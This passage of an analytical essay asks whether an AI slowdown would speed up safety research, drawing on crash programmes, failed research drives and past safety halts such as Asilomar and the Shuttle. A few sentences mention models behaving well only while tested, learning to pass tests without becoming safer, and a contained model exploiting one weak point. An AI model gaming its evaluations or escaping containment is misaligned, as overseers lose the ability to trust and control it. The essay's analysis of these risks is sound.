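Nobody can observe how these projects would have gone without the urgency, so any answer is a guess. Other countries' bomb projects provide a little evidence. German scientists had discovered fission, yet Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but it had its own urgent state programme and help from spies, so its schedule is a poor guide to ordinary research. A peacetime government would have had little reason to pay for huge separation plants, and ten to twenty-five years seems a fair range for the bomb without the urgency.

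Thirteen years after Fleming's observation, there was not enough penicillin to treat one American patient, which gives some indication of the ordinary pace of work. Research had picked up by then, so without a crash programme perhaps eight to fifteen more years would have been enough. Before COVID-19, the fastest vaccine had taken four years to develop, and many had taken far longer. Radar is harder to judge because several countries were developing it before the war, but the wartime effort may have done in five years what would otherwise have taken ten or fifteen.

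Without Apollo, ordinary effort might have taken twenty years to land people on the Moon, or might never have done so. Nobody landed there in the fifty years after the last Apollo mission, even though the technology existed.

| Programme | Time taken | Guess at ordinary time from the same start | Ordinary years per crash year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, January 1942 to July 1945 | 3.5 years | 10–25 years | 3–7 |
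| Microwave radar, 1940 to 1945 | 5 years | 10–15 years | 2–3 |
| Penicillin for the Allied forces, summer 1941 to June 1944 | 3 years | 8–15 years | 3–5 |
| Moon landing, 1961 to July 1969 | 8 years | 20–50 years or more | 2.5–6 or more |
| COVID-19 vaccine, January to December 2020 | 11 months | 4–10 years | 4–11 |

On these guesses, one year of a crash programme replaced between two and eleven ordinary years. A two-year slowdown at the pace of the vaccine work would equal about nine to twenty-two ordinary years, which reaches "decades" only at the top of the range. Fitting thirty ordinary years into one would require a much larger speed-up than any of these programmes probably achieved, with the possible exception of Apollo. If ordinary effort would never have reached the Moon, Apollo's speed-up has no upper limit, but the large number would then mostly reflect how little the ordinary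 effort was achieving.

The Manhattan Project also allows a crude estimate of λ. If ordinary work would have continued at the rate of OSRD's fission contracts, about $5.6 million a year, the project multiplied annual spending by roughly 80. If it went three to seven times as fast as ordinary work would have, λ was between 0.25 and 0.44. But if only a tenth of the money paid for research and the rest for production, research effort rose eightfold, and the same speedup implies a λ between 0.53 and 0.94. The estimate is compatible with the range of 0.4 to 0.8 that seemed defensible for safety research, but doesn't narrow it.

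### Did the programmes just use up older research?

All of these programmes began with science that other people had done slowly. The most serious objection to citing them is that a crash programme applies existing knowledge and can do little without it. OSRD's leaders would largely have agreed. James Conant, one of its most senior scientists, wrote that the agency had to use the basic knowledge it had, and that most advances in pure science stopped for the duration of the war. According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD's leaders recognised that the time for basic research is before a crisis.

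Wartime vaccine programmes are useful to compare because the same agencies worked on many diseases at once, under much the same pressure. Scientists had shown before the war that an influenza vaccine was feasible, and two years after OSRD's medical committee took up the work, the United States could produce 10 million doses for the Army. For anthrax, according to Sampat, a lack of prewar basic research limited what anyone could do. The earlier science probably explains a good deal of the difference in results.

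The history of fission suggests something similar. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed hopes of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine", and Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr thought the chances remote. A Manhattan Project that began that year would have hired the world's best physicists, and they might well have spent the money on larger machines for firing protons at nuclei, although only about one proton in a million hit its target. Enrico Fermi turned to neutrons in 1934, and fission surprised its discoverers in 1938. However, Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and a larger field might have noticed sooner.

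Defenders of crash programmes can reply that people may make little practical use of existing knowledge until something forces them to hurry. Penicillin was known for thirteen years before anyone could produce it in useful amounts. Americans could buy atabrine for about a decade before the studies that made doctors trust it. Biologists had worked on messenger RNA for some thirty years without producing an authorised medicine. German physicists had the same published work on fission as everybody else but never made much practical use of it.

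A crash programme can greatly speed up the final stage of a project while shortening the whole by much less. Penicillin took seventeen years to get from Fleming's laboratory to general use, and the crash programme covered only the last four. If ordinary work would have needed twelve years for that final stage, the whole process would have taken twenty-five. On that assumption, the crash programme made the final stage three times as fast but shortened the whole process by only about a third.

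How much a slowdown would help AI safety depends heavily on how much of the slow work is already done. A short slowdown might accomplish what would otherwise take many years if methods that could make advanced systems safe already exist in a weak or untested form, as penicillin did in 1941. But if some essential idea is missing, as fission was in 1933, a year of enormous effort could easily pass without anyone finding it.

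Crash programmes can also add to the stock of scientific knowledge. OSRD began its work on fission by paying universities to study the basic physics. The failed attempt to synthesise penicillin helped chemists create new forms of the drug in the 1950s. OSRD's medical programme produced only about 2,500 of the roughly 280,000 biomedical papers published from 1939 to 1946. But Gross and Sampat found that it introduced or supported nearly half of the new subjects that researchers later studied most. Its papers were also nearly four times as likely as others on the same subjects to be among the most cited 1 per cent.

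NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* reports that decades later the programme was still associated with about 60 per cent more research in the new subjects it had supported and almost 20 per cent more in established ones. Gross and Sampat studied OSRD's work more broadly by comparing local clusters of technology, such as electronics in one county. By 1970 the clusters with the most wartime funding were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with none. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war, which makes it less likely that OSRD had picked places that were about to grow anyway.

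This is fairly good evidence that gains don't always fade once the pressure ends, although research on malaria drugs surged during the war and fell back afterwards, and the Moon landings stopped in 1972. But lasting effects are of limited help to a short slowdown because they may come too late. Chloroquine arrived too late for the soldiers it was meant for, and a safety method that matures five years after a slowdown ends may arrive after the dangerous system it was meant for.

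### What the successes had in common

Besides a stock of known science, each programme had a goal that everyone could recognise when they reached it, such as a bomb that explodes. The government was also the main customer, and Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who stress that the success of those two projects did not depend on many people and firms adopting the results. Safety methods are different, because every company that builds dangerous systems has to use them.

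Research spending can achieve less without a clear goal or a single customer, as in American energy research. It received $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than Apollo, but the Congressional Research Service reports that observers have generally judged it less successful. It was supposed to provide varied sources of energy, commercial products and a cleaner environment all at once, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The comparison is imperfect because energy research also never took more than 0.1 per cent of GDP, a quarter of the peak share for the bomb or Apollo.

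The organisers usually paid for several approaches at once when they did not know which would work. They did this for the bomb, penicillin and the vaccines, and with penicillin it made up for the leaders' own mistake. Funding several approaches is expensive, and it is easy to give up when money is short or leaders feel sure of themselves. Some economists criticised even Warp Speed, which backed eight vaccines, for backing too few.

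A single body with money and authority also helped. OSRD had direct access to the president, kept track of who was working on what, and could move a project to another agency when it outgrew the laboratory. Its malaria programme divided thousands of compounds among laboratories so that they did not all test the same ones. During the pandemic, nobody divided up drug testing this way, and researchers ran many separate trials of hydroxychloroquine, often competing for the same patients. Central control also has drawbacks. More than a third of OSRD's funding went to MIT and the California Institute of Technology, and Senator Harley Kilgore complained at the time that the agency was missing useful ideas from everyone else.

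Finally, researchers in these programmes quickly learned whether they were making progress. Radar engineers could test a set the same day, and doctors could see within days whether penicillin had cleared an infection. Some AI safety work gets feedback this quickly, but a good test result is a less reliable sign of success when the model may be behaving well only because it is being tested.

These conditions do not guarantee success. The search for a new malaria drug had a clear goal, thousands of candidates, central coordination and great urgency, but produced nothing new in time. The attempt to synthesise penicillin had most of the same advantages and also failed. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat caution against generalising too far from the war. It is also hard to tell from a handful of famous successes which conditions matter most, and Gross and Sampat list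 what failed crisis programmes could teach among the questions economists have yet to answer.

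## Where has urgent research delivered less than hoped?

Lists of famous crash programmes make urgency look more effective than it is, because people remember successes like the Manhattan Project, while programmes that miss their goals tend to turn into ordinary research without much notice. Governments also put urgent effort into curing cancer, preventing HIV and shooting down nuclear missiles, and fell well short of their hopes each time. Economists have studied what happens to scientists in general when money or a crisis draws them to a new subject, and those results depend less on which examples someone chooses.

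### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. According to *National Cancer Act of 1971*, a short history of the law that followed, Nixon wanted "the same kind of concentrated effort" that had split the atom and put people on the Moon. Congress approved the money, and Nixon later said that the federal cancer budget had more than doubled in two years, to over $450 million.

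Brennan, Federico and Dyer (2010) write in *The war on cancer* that Nixon aimed to cure cancer by 1976. In his speech about the doubled budget, however, Nixon said that nobody could control or even predict how fast the programme would go. According to *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*, Benno Schmidt, who had helped to get the law passed and chaired the panel that oversaw the programme, was asking for patience by 1977.

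Brennan and colleagues reported that after 39 years and more than $100 billion, the adult death rate from cancer, adjusted for the population's size and age, had fallen by less than 5 per cent. The death rate from heart disease had fallen by more than 64 per cent. This comparison understates what cancer researchers achieved, because smoking caused a huge rise in cancer deaths in the late twentieth century, which hid the gains from better prevention and treatment. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* points out that American cancer death rates had been falling since the early 1990s. In January 2026 the American Cancer Society announced that 70 per cent of patients now survive at least five years (cited in Hemminki, Zitricky and colleagues, 2026, *Recent survival trends in the most fatal cancers in the Nordic countries*). Survival rates overstate progress somewhat, because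 a patient diagnosed earlier lives longer after diagnosis even if the treatment does nothing.

*Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* lists the leukaemia drug imatinib, a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, and much basic biology among the programme's other successes. These are worth having, but most of them arrived decades after 1971.

The war on cancer is weak evidence about what a large surge can do, because the budget only doubled. With λ between 0.4 and 0.8, doubling the effort makes research 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, which is too small a speedup to expect a cure for cancer in five years. It is better evidence about the choice of goal, because cancer turned out to be many diseases with different causes, and researchers could cure some of them without coming close to curing the rest. "Solving alignment" may also turn out to be many separate problems.

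### An HIV vaccine in about two years

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. According to MIT Technology Review, she also said a vaccine should be "ready for testing in approximately two years". People often remember her forecast as bolder. The Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*, for example, reports that she hoped a vaccine could be produced within two years.

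A lack of money was not the main problem, at least later on. IAVI, a non-profit AIDS vaccine developer, reported that yearly spending on preventive AIDS vaccine research nearly tripled from $327 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2007, and was still $859 million in 2010. Yet only one vaccine regimen has ever reduced the risk of infection in a human trial, according to the Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy*. Researchers who tested it in Thailand reported in 2009 that it was 31 per cent effective, too little to bring it to market. A redesigned version failed in South Africa. Merck's vaccine may have made some men more likely to catch HIV, and two later vaccines had no useful effect.

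In 2026 a consortium that had worked on the problem for 14 years produced protective levels of antibodies in only one monkey with an ordinary immune system. Fewer than half of the animals responded at all. Gray (2026) expects the next trial of whether a vaccine protects people to be at least five years away, or at least 47 years after Heckler's announcement.

Disappointing results are hard to blame on the scientists. *Pandemics and the English Language* points out that people of comparable skill and dedication worked on COVID-19, on HIV and on malaria, for which the search for a vaccine has lasted at least 60 years. But HIV differs greatly from the virus that causes COVID-19. *HIV vaccines* (Johnston, Scarlatti and colleagues, 2021) notes that most people who catch COVID-19 mount an effective immune response and recover. Vaccine designers therefore had a successful natural response to imitate,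 which HIV patients seldom provide. HIV also mutates very fast and is shielded by sugar molecules that human cells carry too.

The unsuccessful search for an HIV vaccine helped researchers develop vaccines for COVID-19. Biologists had learned to stabilise the proteins on the surface of HIV, and according to *Forty years of investment in HIV research*, the same technology produced the stabilised spike protein in four effective COVID-19 vaccines. HIV researchers had also built a network of trial sites with trained staff that vaccine developers could use immediately in 2020. Meanwhile, drug researchers found another way to prevent HIV infection. Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, prevents it almost completely, according to allAfrica's *Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir Continues to Show Strong HIV Prevention Results*.

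AI safety researchers do not know whether their problem is more like COVID-19 or HIV. If it is like HIV, a year of intense work might produce tools that other people find valuable ten years later, but very little protection in the meantime. The history of lenacapavir suggests that researchers should also look for substitutes for alignment. A slowdown that failed to produce well-aligned models might still produce monitoring and containment good enough to use badly aligned ones.

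### A shield against missiles

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, spent about $30 billion over ten years on lasers, particle beams, sensors and interceptors. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that even deciding whether lasers and particle beams could work as missile defences would take a decade or more of intensive research. The programme never produced a shield against a Soviet attack, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed it and refocused it on shorter-range missiles.

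The programme did advance the technology for hitting a missile directly with an interceptor. Astronomers benefited from military work on correcting atmospheric blur, and a small spacecraft carrying the programme's sensors mapped the Moon in 1994. Some supporters also credit the programme with pressuring the Soviet Union, a claim historians dispute.

Missile defense engineers faced an opponent who could respond, unlike the engineers on Apollo. Soviet designers could add decoys or more warheads, often for less than it cost to counter them. AI safety research faces some of the same difficulty, because a model may learn to pass its tests without becoming safer, and doubling the testing budget would not necessarily reveal this.

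### The cost of changing subject

A sudden expansion of AI safety research would depend on people who now do something else. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how willing biomedical scientists are to change direction for money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside funds, typically $2–3 million, for research on a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how closely each topic resembled a scientist's earlier work and observed which scientists competed for the money. The more money a scientist passes up to avoid an unfamiliar topic, the harder the change must be.

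In a summary of the research, Myers (2019) estimated that changing a scientist's work by 30 per cent would cost roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards through any of its common grant types. Familiarity with the topic affected applications far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose work was closest to the topic affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

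Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winning funding led scientists to publish more, and on subjects closer to what the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years, by which time a two-year slowdown would be over.

At $4 million each, moving 1,000 researchers into AI safety would cost $4 billion. The true figure could be much lower, since a company can reassign its own staff, and many of them would be doing similar work. Someone who trains models to write better code already has most of the skills needed to train them to admit mistakes. Moving into interpretability or the design of international inspections would be a bigger change. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

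A crisis can draw researchers into a field when money would not. Hot Air's *How science beat the virus* (2020) reports that Myers and colleagues surveyed 2,500 researchers in the United States, Canada and Europe during the pandemic and found that 32 per cent had shifted their work towards it. Those who shifted included neuroscientists who study smell and physicists who had never worked on disease. Whether AI researchers would do the same probably depends on how many of them believe there is an emergency.

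### How well do newcomers do?

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents to see what happens when scientists change subject. It compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited before, which gives a rough measure of how far they had moved. The further they had moved, the less likely their paper was to be among the most cited in its field. This "pivot penalty" appeared almost everywhere in science and had grown over five decades.

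Scientists may change subject because their careers are already going badly, so Hill and colleagues looked at events that scientists had not chosen. The penalty still appeared when a retraction undermined earlier work and pushed researchers to other subjects, and when the pandemic drew them to COVID-19. Papers on COVID-19 were heavily cited, but those by scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse than those by scientists who were closer to the subject.

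*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds the penalty even among people applying for doctorates in a new discipline, who have hardly any expertise or reputation to lose. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. However, *Become a better you* (2021) reports that scientists who changed direction most between the early and late parts of their careers tended to raise their impact most. Both findings can be true, since a change may set a researcher back at first and help years later. Another possible explanation is that successful scientists feel freer to change. A short slowdown would cover only the first years after a change, so the pessimistic studies are more relevant.

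Having a referee who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty applicants faced in admissions. The evidence is only suggestive, but it supports pairing newcomers with people who know the field. AI safety would soon run short of such people. If 10,000 researchers joined the roughly 600 technical specialists of 2025, there would be about 17 newcomers per specialist.

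Citations are a poor measure of how useful safety research is. Newcomers may get fewer partly because nobody in the field knows them, and a safety method can work well without being cited. An engineer who moves between teams at the same company also keeps the same tools, models and colleagues. The penalty for the average move into AI safety could therefore be fairly small, although it is unlikely to be zero.

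### What the rush to COVID-19 produced

*What Drives Innovation?* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2022) estimated how many drug and vaccine trials COVID-19 would have attracted if it had been an ordinary disease. Across 75 diseases, those with a 1 per cent larger market had about 0.43 per cent more trials. Under the paper's central assumptions about how many people COVID-19 might kill, that implied about 150 trials in 2020, but researchers started 1,433. Depending on the assumptions, the actual number was between 4 and 26 times what market size implied.

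Public institutions ran 70 per cent of the COVID-19 trials, so profit was evidently not the main motive. The total number of new trials rose by 38 per cent in one year. Trials for other diseases fell by about 10 per cent in mid-2020 but recovered by the end of the year. However, *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2021) looked at publications and grants as well as trials, and concluded that the shift to COVID-19 research had displaced unrelated research. For AI safety, some displacement is desirable if the displaced work would have made models more capable.

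A large rise in the number of trials need not bring a large rise in knowledge. Agarwal and Gaule say they paid less attention to quality, which other sources found to be poor. Bugin and Woodcock, of the US Food and Drug Administration, judged in 2021 that only about 5 per cent of the arms in COVID-19 treatment trials were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 686 papers on the disease with earlier papers from the same journals. Journals took a median of 13 days to accept the COVID-19 papers, against 110 days for the others, and the COVID-19 papers were of lower quality in every type of study. Route Fifty's *How Science Beat the Virus* (2020) adds that overconfident newcomers published misleading work on subjects they knew little about.

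Much of the waste came from duplication, as with the competing trials of hydroxychloroquine. Agarwal and Gaule also mention a model in which a crisis draws too many researchers to quick projects, such as testing existing drugs, and too few to slower ones, such as developing vaccines. A slowdown with a fixed end date would also tempt researchers to choose quick projects. A researcher with twelve months may prefer to publish another test for a familiar kind of bad behaviour in AI systems, even if a method that takes ten months to show any result would benefit everybody more.

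The pandemic was an unusually bad time to do research. Laboratories closed, and Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?* describes a survey in which scientists' average working week fell from 61.4 hours to 54.4. AI safety researchers could also coordinate more easily than thousands of separate hospitals, because a few companies hold most of the best models and chips, though those companies may not share their plans with one another.

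### When money grows faster than people

Salaries make up most of research spending and scientists take years to train, so a government that suddenly spends more may end up paying the same people better. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with American survey data on pay (from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, 1999). Federal research spending raised wages significantly, most of all in defence specialities such as aeronautical engineering. Civil and mining engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise.

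Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because some of the money goes to higher pay for researchers. If the same were true of safety research, 30 times the spending would buy only 20 to 23 times the work. A sudden 30-fold rise would presumably drive up pay much more than the gradual changes Goolsbee studied. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for everyone else, so public money can crowd out private work.

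Later research is evidence against crowding out. The think tank ITIF (2021) summarises a study by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, which covered rich countries over 23 years and found that each dollar of American defence research led to about 52 cents of additional research spending. The two results are partly compatible, because firms that have to pay their engineers more will also report spending more.

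A slowdown avoids part of Goolsbee's problem if companies cut their capability research, because the researchers who were doing it become available for safety work at their existing salaries. Otherwise, safety teams have to outbid some of the best-funded employers in the world for them.

Rapid growth in US research funding also caused problems when it stopped. Congress doubled the NIH's budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, and universities built laboratories and hired scientists who would need grants of their own. Then the budget levelled off, and inflation reduced its value. The NIH had funded nearly one in three applications during the doubling, but by 2006 it was funding about one in five. Researchers spent more time writing proposals, and young scientists who had begun their training during the boom finished it when grants were harder to get.

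The doubling took five years and paid for plenty of good science, but the trouble that followed could also follow a surge in safety funding. A capable researcher who expects that funding to collapse when a slowdown ends has good reason not to leave a secure job for safety work. Employees whom a company moves to safety work temporarily can return to their old jobs, which protects them but breaks up the safety teams.

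Research programmes can also be stopped much faster than they can be started. An African consortium won a $45 million American grant for HIV vaccine research in 2023 and was about to enrol its first volunteers when the US government froze foreign aid in early 2025. NPR's *The near death -- and last-minute reprieve -- of a trial* (2026) quotes Penny Moore, a virologist on the project, as saying that a trial takes many months to prepare but "you can shut it down almost immediately". A safety programme that could end whenever a rival releases a better model would have the same weakness.

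### Do a few good results make up for the rest?

A few good projects were enough to make pandemic research useful, even if most of it was poor. By mid-December 2020 there were 222 candidate vaccines in development. Regulators authorised two for emergency use that month, and vaccination changed the course of the pandemic from 2021 onwards. RECOVERY, a large British trial, showed in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial also showed that hydroxychloroquine did not help, a question dozens of small trials had failed to settle.

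If a few results matter enormously, a large number of projects can make up for low average quality. Suppose one safety project in 1,000 leads to something decisive. The chance of at least one such result is about 10 per cent with 100 projects and 63 per cent with 1,000. If newcomers are only half as likely to succeed, 3,000 of their projects would still have a 78 per cent chance of producing one. This is a strong reply to the pivot penalty, provided that the projects are different enough to succeed or fail independently, since 3,000 versions of the same idea are little more likely to succeed than one.

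Someone also has to recognise which results are good. The RECOVERY trial could identify effective drugs because it randomised thousands of patients and counted deaths. AI safety has no equally trusted test, and poor work makes good results harder to find by using up reviewers' time and access to models. If a developer trusts a bad safety method, the outcome may be worse than if it had no method.

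The reply also fits some safety problems better than others. A single insight into how to read a model's aims could be decisive whatever else the field got wrong. But when the task is to contain a dangerous model, strong defences don't make up for a careless one, because an attacker, or the model itself, needs only one weak point. For that kind of work, average quality matters a great deal, and the worst work may matter most.

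## What was gained when a risky activity was halted for safety?

Scientists, governments and companies have halted risky activities in genetics, virology, spaceflight and aviation until they had made them safer. A slowdown in AI would have more in common with these halts than with crash programmes, which add effort but rarely stop anything. The halted activities usually resumed, so there is some evidence of whether the original problems came back.

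### Two halts in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and give people cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from tumour viruses.

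Seven months later, in February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the danger. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. For the riskier experiments, scientists would also have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Nobody had such bacteria yet, and Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, needed more than a year to breed them. In June 1976, the NIH turned the Asilomar principles into rules for the researchers it funded.

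Scientists resumed the experiments before anyone had measured the risk. Government researchers didn't test it until the late 1970s, when they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that the DNA in this form infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. The NIH relaxed its rules several times as such evidence came in, and nobody has traced an outbreak to the kind of experiment that worried Berg.

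So the pause probably produced little safety progress in the strict sense, because the probability of catastrophe seems to have been tiny all along. But it produced rules that kept the experiments contained while researchers learned how small the risk was. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with doing much to stop research from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks. That is a little generous, since the understanding came later, but the rules have lasted, and American universities still run biosafety committees to review these experiments. Asilomar was also an easy case, because most of the scientists depended on a few public funders and no company was yet selling anything made with recombinant DNA.

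The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted much longer and settled less. In this research, virologists make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly in order to study it. In the summer of 2014, a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Another government laboratory had sent out a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu. That October, the government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause at first covered 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten.

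Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months spent mostly on deliberation. An advisory board met repeatedly, the National Academies held two public meetings, and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote an assessment of more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon could tell which experiments were riskier than others but could not estimate how likely an accident was, because too little was known about how often people make mistakes in laboratories. Three years would have been long enough to collect some of that data, but the pause came with little funding for it.

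The pause did lead to a new rule that a federal panel would review any experiment likely to create a virus that could cause a pandemic. The panel saw only a handful of projects in the next few years, because the agencies funding the research chose which ones to send it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a second halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. The second halt, within eight years, suggests that the first did not solve the problem.

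### Apollo 1 and the 737 MAX

Engineers who halt a machine after an accident usually have a better idea of what to fix. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts inside the Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained high-pressure pure oxygen and a lot of nylon and Velcro, which burn fiercely in such an atmosphere. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and because it opened inwards, the pressure from the fire held it shut.

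No American astronaut flew for 21 months after the Apollo 1 fire. Engineers built a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced most of the flammable material, protected the wiring, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. They then set fire to mock-ups of the cabin to check that flames would not spread. Work on the rockets continued, and the lunar lander was late anyway, so the fire probably delayed the Moon landing by much less than 21 months.

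No Apollo crew had another cabin fire, but the halt mostly made NASA act on what it already knew. Engineers understood that pure oxygen was dangerous, but the danger was easy to accept after sixteen crewed flights without a cabin fire. NASA also did not apply its new caution everywhere. In 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 because its heater switches could not handle the voltage at the launch site, a mismatch that dated from before the fire.

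The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX has a similar history. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a bad reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, estimated that the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

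Boeing hoped to return the MAX to service within months, but the American grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to stop overpowering the pilots, and regulators required new simulator training. During this work, they also found wiring that ran too close together and a fault in how the flight computer responded to errors. A grounding with a fixed end date might have ended before anyone noticed either problem.

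Investigators have not blamed MCAS for any crash since, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft. But Boeing still had problems in its factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, and the company then failed 33 of 89 checks in an FAA audit. Homeland Security News Wire cites the MAX as a case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, because Boeing was rushing to catch up with Airbus. Twenty months of scrutiny fixed the software but did much less to reduce the competitive pressure that had helped produce it.

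### Did the Space Shuttle's reforms last?

The Space Shuttle is the best test of whether safety gains last, because NASA halted it after two fatal accidents 17 years apart, and independent panels investigated both. In the first, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket because cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but because the Shuttle had always come back, NASA had gradually accepted the damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the "normalization of deviance".

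The Shuttle did not fly for 32 months. Engineers added a third O-ring and heaters to the joint, and a metal lip that kept the joint from opening under pressure. They also improved many other parts and gave crews a way to bail out while the Shuttle was gliding. The investigating commission, chaired by William Rogers, wanted NASA to change too. The agency set up a safety office at its headquarters and gave up its plan to launch about twice a month. Most commercial satellites moved to other rockets, which removed one reason to hurry.

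The redesigned joint caused no accidents in the remaining 110 missions. The changes to the organisation had largely lapsed by 1 February 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on its way home and another seven people died. Insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and punctured the left wing. Foam had hit Shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them.

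The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter of its report to the similarities between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, and concluded that habits from before *Challenger* had returned. Managers worried too little when hardware behaved in ways its designers had not intended, safety staff kept quiet, and everyone was under pressure to meet the schedule. NASA wanted to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date.

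The Board identified several causes of the relapse. The Rogers Commission had wanted the new office to have direct authority over safety work throughout NASA, but it never got that authority. Safety staff still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. During the 1990s the Shuttle's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power, and its workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. The cuts must have looked harmless after 87 successful missions in a row.

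Even so, the Shuttle probably became safer. It lost one crew in its first 25 missions and one in the next 110. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25, the chance of losing no more than one crew in those 110 missions would have been only about 6 per cent. In 2011, NASA retrospectively estimated that the chance of losing a Shuttle had fallen from about 1 in 10 on early missions to 1 in 90 by the end. The halts do not account for all of this improvement, because engineers also upgraded the engines and other parts between the halts.

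The halt after *Columbia* also showed that engineers could not be sure of a repair until they flew it. NASA spent 29 months trying to stop the foam from falling, but on the first flight back, in July 2005, another large piece came off. It missed the Shuttle. NASA stopped flying for almost another year, then completed 21 missions without losing a crew. AI developers may have the same difficulty confirming repairs if some faults appear only when a model is training at full scale.

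### Panic, neglect and what survives them

Public-health experts call this decline in their field the cycle of panic and neglect. Governments spend heavily on preparedness after an epidemic or an attack, then cut back. American funding to help states and cities prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax letters, to $675 million in 2020. A similar programme for hospitals lost nearly half its budget over roughly the same period, and inflation made both cuts deeper. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the government gave out about 85 million N95 masks from its emergency stockpile. It never replaced most of them, and hospitals ran short when COVID-19 arrived.

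Preparations held up better where governments had changed the law. A MERS outbreak killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. The country then let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency and expanded health officials' powers to trace contacts through phone and payment records. Koreans had mostly stopped worrying about MERS by 2020, but officials could use both powers within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases.

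These cases suggest that gains last when they don't depend on people continuing to choose them. A redesigned hatch works whether or not anyone remembers the fire. A law stays in force unless someone makes the effort to change it, and others may object. Others can use a published method even if the group that developed it disbands. Vigilance, staffing and managers' attention, however, must be kept up every year, and they compete with goals that bring results sooner.

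A written rule offers less protection if the people it binds can ignore it. The Shuttle's original specification forbade the fuel tank to shed debris that could damage the vehicle, yet NASA flew for two decades in violation of that rule. However, vigilance does not always fade quickly. The management scholars Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch satellites and found that they learned more from failures than from successes and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. A halt that follows an accident may therefore have more lasting benefits than a precautionary one.

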